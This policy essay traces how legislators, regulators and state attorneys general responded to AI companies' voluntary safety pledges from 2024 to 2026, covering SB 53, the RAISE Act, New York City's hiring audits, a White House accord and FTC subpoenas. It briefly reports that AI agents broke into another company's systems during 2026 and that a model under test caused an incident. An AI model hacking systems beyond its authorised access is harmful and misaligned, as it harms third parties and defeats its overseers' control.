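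Most AI safety pledges so far look more like the 2018 disinformation code than the carmakers' agreement. The companies promised activities, such as testing and sharing information, and academics and campaign groups have done most of the assessments of whether they complied. The Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework and xAI's limit on its models' dishonesty are exceptions, because anyone can see whether a company met them. But xAI set its own limit and could interpret it as it liked, whereas the carmakers had to meet a figure they had agreed with the Commission, on a test they did not control.

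## How lawmakers and regulators responded to unmet AI commitments

In July 2024, two months after OpenAI dissolved the team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, five US senators asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company still planned to keep the promise. They also asked for a new commitment to let government agencies test OpenAI's next model before release. Altman answered publicly that at least 20% of the company's computing resources would go to safety efforts "across the entire company". The original pledge was for research on controlling systems much more intelligent than people, so he kept the number but let more kinds of work count towards it. He also said that OpenAI was arranging early access for the US AI Safety Institute.

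The senators asked OpenAI for a new promise even though they doubted one it had already made. Their request doesn't necessarily mean they found OpenAI convincing. Congress was not close to passing a frontier AI law, and a public promise at least gave them something to hold the company to. Officials ask for what they think they can get, so their requests are an imperfect guide to what they believe.

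### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025, it advertised that the model beat its competitors by "meaningful margins" but published no safety report. Three weeks later it released a six-page summary, which one AI governance specialist called "meager". A longer report appeared in late June. Critics said the delay violated the Seoul commitments, the 2023 White House commitments and an October 2023 code of conduct.

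That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, they wanted Google to do three things:

- define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model;
- publish safety evaluations on a set timetable for every future release;
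- name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model, and say when they did so.

Each request closes a gap that the dispute had exposed. For instance, Google had called the March release "experimental", but under the lawmakers' definition that label would no longer have excused a late report. The signatories had concluded that Google broke its word, yet they asked it for a more precise promise rather than asking for a law. This is consistent with treating the failure as a lesson in how to design commitments, though PauseAI may also have kept the requests modest to attract more signatures. The sixty signatories were a small share of Parliament's more than 1,400 members and were probably more worried about AI than their colleagues.

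Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The lawmakers had complained in their letter that Google would not confirm whether the institute took part, so the reply gave them one of the facts they wanted, five months after the release. In the statement Nolan quotes, Google named no other tester and gave no dates. In February 2026, critics made much the same complaint about Google's stronger "Deep Think" mode, so the letter does not seem to have changed the company's habits much.

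Other companies used definitions in a similar way. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that the model was "not a frontier model", since other OpenAI models did better on many tests. A company can easily avoid a pledge that applies only to frontier models if it decides which of its models are at the frontier.

### From safety frameworks to state laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release. These duties, the law's strictest, apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

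The bill's findings come close to citing failed commitments as a reason for the bill. According to the findings, the major developers voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. The findings do not name any company or say that anyone broke a promise. No known frontier AI law comes closer to citing failed commitments as its reason.

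State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had used the pledges differently a year earlier, when he defended another bill, SB 1047, by saying it only asked large AI companies to do the safety testing they had already committed to. A company that has promised to test its models can hardly call testing impossible. Voluntary commitments used this way strengthen the case for a law instead of heading one off, even if every company has kept its word. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but SB 53 kept the safety framework. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because, without it, competition might tempt developers to cut back their own safety and disclosure programmes.

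New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027 and also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An early version required an annual outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Illinois's SB 315 combines similar requirements with annual audits.

The state laws deal with some kinds of failed commitment better than others.

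| Kind of failure | What the state laws do about it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Broken pledge | penalise a company that ignores its own framework | the company still writes the framework |
| Weakened pledge | SB 53 makes the company publish important changes and its reasons | the company can still loosen its limits |
| Lapsed pledge | SB 53 requires a yearly review of the framework | the review may change nothing |
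| Unverifiable pledge | SB 53 bans materially false statements about compliance; SB 315 adds audits | companies can withhold security details and trade secrets |

If SB 53 had applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish a report by the day of release or risk a penalty. Google might have argued that its "experimental" release was exempt, because the law excludes models that a company shares mainly for development or evaluation, but that argument would be hard to make about a model open to the general public.

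Weakened pledges are the largest remaining gap in the law. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a thin framework, as Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing, while its more demanding promises are not covered by it.

The European Union also reused the industry's frameworks. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to show that they comply. The code includes a safety framework. The EU had similarly combined promises and law for its disinformation code.

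California, New York and Brussels all used the companies' promises as a starting point for their rules. They seem to have thought the promised measures were worthwhile but doubted that companies would keep the promises without being required to. There may also have been a simpler political reason, since it is awkward for a company to lobby against its own policy.

### New York City's hiring audits

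New York City's experience with a different kind of AI audit shows that binding rules can also fail. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, allows employers to screen applicants with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool passed 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

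For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents New York City requires from those that use automated hiring tools. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, because the rules cover only tools that replace human judgement or largely outweigh it. Each employer decides whether its own tool does so, and outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts nothing is exempt or ignoring the law.

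In December 2025, New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced the law. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

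Other states that later regulated AI in hiring mostly did not require independent audits. Colorado's 2024 law relied on impact assessments that a company could carry out itself. Illinois banned discriminatory uses that same year and required employers to tell workers about their use of AI. California's 2025 regulations let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, but do not require testing. Employers' objections to the cost of audits would explain the lack of a requirement just as well as New York's failure would. Colorado and Illinois acted before the comptroller's review, and neither law mentions New York.

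Lawmakers kept proposing audits for frontier AI after earlier attempts failed. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which contained a yearly audit, and New York's legislators removed the audit from the RAISE Act, but Illinois then included one in SB 315. A law that applies above a certain level of computing power and revenue avoids the worst flaw in Local Law 144, because a large AI company can't easily declare itself exempt, though nothing indicates that its drafters learned this from New York City's experience. The comptroller also found that an audit requirement achieves little if the agency enforcing it waits for complaints, which applies however a law defines the companies it covers.

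### The pledges and the Senate bill of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems, and other developers soon made similar disclosures. Members of Congress who had discussed frontier AI for years then tried to write a bill quickly. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week.

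Two days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Among other things, he proposed that AI companies accept embedded evaluators, meaning outside specialists who work inside a company and can follow a model's development. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. Both companies had weakened earlier promises to pause. The new pledge has an advantage over those promises because evaluators inside a company might notice when it breaks its other commitments. But the company could presumably withdraw the evaluators' access whenever it chose.

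The Senate draft went much further. It would have imposed a duty of care on developers and let the commerce secretary ask them for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. That override would have been a drawback for supporters of SB 53.

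On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about the bill. The signatories included Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed.

As their reasons, they first cited the summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, which had multiplied that month when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. They then accused AI companies of having "broken the public trust time and again" by releasing products that endangered users. They did not name a broken pledge in the letter. Their complaint about commitments was that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies are keeping them.

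The signatories supported the new pledges, calling the companies' recent commitments to transparency "a step forward", but objected that these went only as far as the companies allowed. They doubted that the pledges would be enough and wanted a law.

Two of the individuals had a history with the subject. Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now asked for binding standards, had asked AI companies in 2024 for a voluntary promise not to punish employees who spoke out. He had also supported SB 1047 that summer, so he apparently wanted both voluntary promises and binding rules all along, rather than turning to binding rules after two more years of disappointment. He seems to have asked each audience for what it could give.

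On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the Senate talks had stalled and that senators might not introduce a bill before the November election. Later that day, six companies signed the White House accord.

### What the accord asked for

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, and has four layers of checks. In December the companies agreed to dates for these checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

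| Layer | What the company should do | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | monitor models during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks | announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | assess the controls independently | hire one by 31 December 2026 |
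| Independent board committee | receive reports from the teams and auditors, and oversee repairs | "aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 |

According to Mascellino, the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it contains no penalty for ignoring them. Trump called it "morally binding".

Critics focused on the accord's lack of a penalty and its failure to define auditors' qualifications. Nat Purser works for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits of all frontier developers. She argued in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful because the reasons for their behavior become harder to understand. If she is right, the voluntary terms companies accept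 in 2026 may be too weak for the models of 2027.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta defended the accord as "a start" and said it was not the only thing the companies would ever do. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, also defended it, saying he saw no conflict between innovation and safety. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said outsiders would find it very hard to inspect such complex models. That argument is hard to reconcile with the accord, which relies on an outside auditor to inspect them.

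Speed is a better argument for the accord. Congress had no bill to pass. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technical progress had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete and that agreement was "elusive". If the companies keep to the December dates, all six will have an external auditor within about three months of signing, which is sooner than even a popular law would usually take effect.

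The accord cannot fully explain why the Senate bill died, because the talks had already stalled when the companies signed. Senators may have known that a White House agreement was coming, however, and the accord may since have given opponents of legislation an argument. The companies made the embedded-evaluator pledges while the talks were still going on, and the civil-society letter suggests that these pledges did not satisfy the people pressing hardest for a law.

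### Why a sceptical record did not stop the White House

The administration accepted the accord although five of the six companies had only partly kept their 2023 promises. It may have done so without trusting them more than their critics did. The legislator in the worked example valued a pledge at 0.54 after a breach and a bill certain to pass at 0.80. An official could agree with both figures but think the law would slow the industry, a harm he puts at 0.30. The law would then be worth only 0.50 to him, so he would prefer the pledge despite the breach. If he put the harm above 0.80, he would prefer even a worthless pledge to the law.

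Trump has said that AI is vital for competition with other countries and for the American stock market, and he has resisted anything that might hinder it. An administration that opposes regulation can therefore be very receptive to a new commitment, in the sense of endorsing it, without showing much belief in the companies' promises.

In October, the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, rather than simply take the companies at their word. Its leaders, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and three other officials, warned AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The task force also began planning a system for developers to report security breaches and similar problems to the government. But Stan (2026) noted in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day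 clock* that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

The December dates tightened the agreement further. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that they added "heft" to the agreement. The dates make the agreement easier to check, since a company will either have an auditor on 1 January or not. But they don't make the auditor's findings public, and the companies still face no stated penalty for missing a date.

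### Enforcing promises under consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, may be able to punish some broken pledges without a new law because it can act against deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their choices. The agency has used this power for decades against companies that broke their own privacy policies, which were also voluntary promises. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating an order that had settled such charges.

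On 30 September 2026, the day after the accord, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. It sought marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The request for marketing materials suggests that the agency is comparing what the companies said with what they did. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

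A safety pledge is harder to enforce in this way than a privacy policy. The companies made the Seoul promises to governments, and few people choose a chatbot based on whether its maker reports on external testing. A company that openly revises its safety framework may not have misled anyone. A false claim such as "we test every model before release" would be a better target for enforcement, because a customer could reasonably rely on it.

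State officials tried a similar approach on 14 October, when eight states sued OpenAI in separate cases, alleging that it had promoted ChatGPT as safe and suitable for young people without adequately disclosing the risks. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that Arizona also accused the company of letting commercial priorities displace its original public-interest mission. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that the attorneys general "did not wait for federal artificial intelligence rules". OpenAI said that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. The courts have not yet decided whether any of the claims are true.

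This kind of enforcement appeals to an administration that doesn't want new rules. In the weeks before the accord, Trump and people close to him had pointed to existing law as a reason not to regulate, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. Such enforcement could also make companies more cautious about what they promise, because their lawyers will recommend vague public commitments if only precise ones expose them to lawsuits. Google's withdrawal from part of the EU's disinformation code suggests that companies think this way.

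### After the midterm elections

In November, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so some of these voters may have been thinking about data centres' effect on electricity bills.

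Several proposals for the new Congress would make the accord's main measures compulsory. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, listed robust outside evaluation among his priorities. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the House, Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she had written with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting, require audits when AI systems help build their successors, and override only state laws that are less strict. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him.

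Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated. It would require large developers to test their models, publish safety plans and submit to regular review by registered outside evaluators. The government could stop a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over a foreseeable, near-term danger that could cost more than $1 billion or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The bill would override some state laws on the same subjects.

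Anthropic had abandoned its unconditional pause pledge because, it said, one company could not bind itself alone. A law that also binds its competitors is the logical remedy. But the law firm notes that, based on what the companies have disclosed, none of the recent incidents came near the draft's threshold for stopping a model. Legislators who doubt the company's promises may also doubt its bill. Many Americans expressed similar doubts about the industry's proposals when Verasight asked them whose interests those proposals served.

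Lawmakers may also come to distrust technology executives because of scandals unrelated to safety pledges. If they cite such a scandal to argue that executives cannot police themselves, their argument applies equally to AI safety promises. However, a researcher would be mistaken to count it as a reaction to a failed AI commitment.

By 4 December, Congress had not agreed on what a law should contain or whether it should override state laws. The Democrats' 56 Senate seats are fewer than the 60 votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and well short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Still, the election probably raised the chance of a law, and in the worked example a higher chance of a law can be enough to make a legislator refuse a pledge. Congress could therefore become less willing to accept voluntary commitments in 2027 without its members trusting the companies any less.

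### Broken pledges or the incidents of 2026

The new interest in binding rules may be a response to unmet commitments, but the main alternative explanation is the incidents of 2026. What people asked for and the reasons they gave help distinguish between these explanations.

| Response | Unmet commitment cited? | Incidents of 2026 cited? | Request or result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US senators' letter to OpenAI, July 2024 | yes, a named pledge | too early | an answer and a new pledge |
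| UK lawmakers' letter to Google, August 2025 | yes, a named pledge | too early | a more precise pledge |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | in part: uneven voluntary reporting | too early | a binding rule |
| Civil-society letter, September 2026 | in general terms | yes | binding standards and audits |
| White House accord, September 2026 | no | indirectly, in its wording on hacking | a new pledge with auditors |
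| Task force's warning, October 2026 | no | yes | prompt reports and repairs |
| Eight states' lawsuits, October 2026 | mostly safety claims to consumers | yes | penalties and court orders |

The first large incident became public in July 2026, so the incidents cannot explain the state laws of 2025 or the start of the federal effort. Obernolte had already introduced a frontier AI bill in June, and Anthropic published the framework behind its own draft the same month. The FTC also took its first steps before the incident was disclosed.

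After July, however, the incidents determined how quickly lawmakers and regulators acted. The Senate talks produced a draft within two months, while no comparable activity followed Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge in February. The accord specifically calls for companies to stop their models from hacking into systems, and an incident with an Anthropic model under test prompted the task force's first action, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). The new AI safety caucus in the House plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, but it announced no similar plan for when companies miss a commitment.

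The contents of the proposals are less informative than their timing about what prompted them. The leading proposals in Congress include incident reports and a "kill switch" (a reliable means of stopping a system), which someone alarmed by an incident might ask for. They also include audits and deadlines, which someone disappointed by a pledge might ask for, but an incident can also make a person want audits.

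Failed pledges may still have influenced how officials understood the incidents. A senator who knew that the companies had promised to test for such dangers had less reason to see the hacking of a company as bad luck in a new industry, or to accept another promise as the remedy. Civil-society groups made roughly this argument in their letter, but most of them wanted regulation anyway, and no senator is known to have said that a broken pledge changed their vote.

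The accord's deadlines could provide a clearer case of how officials respond to an unmet commitment. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027, and no new incident occurs that month, officials will be able to name the company that missed the deadline, and Congress will have several bills it could amend.
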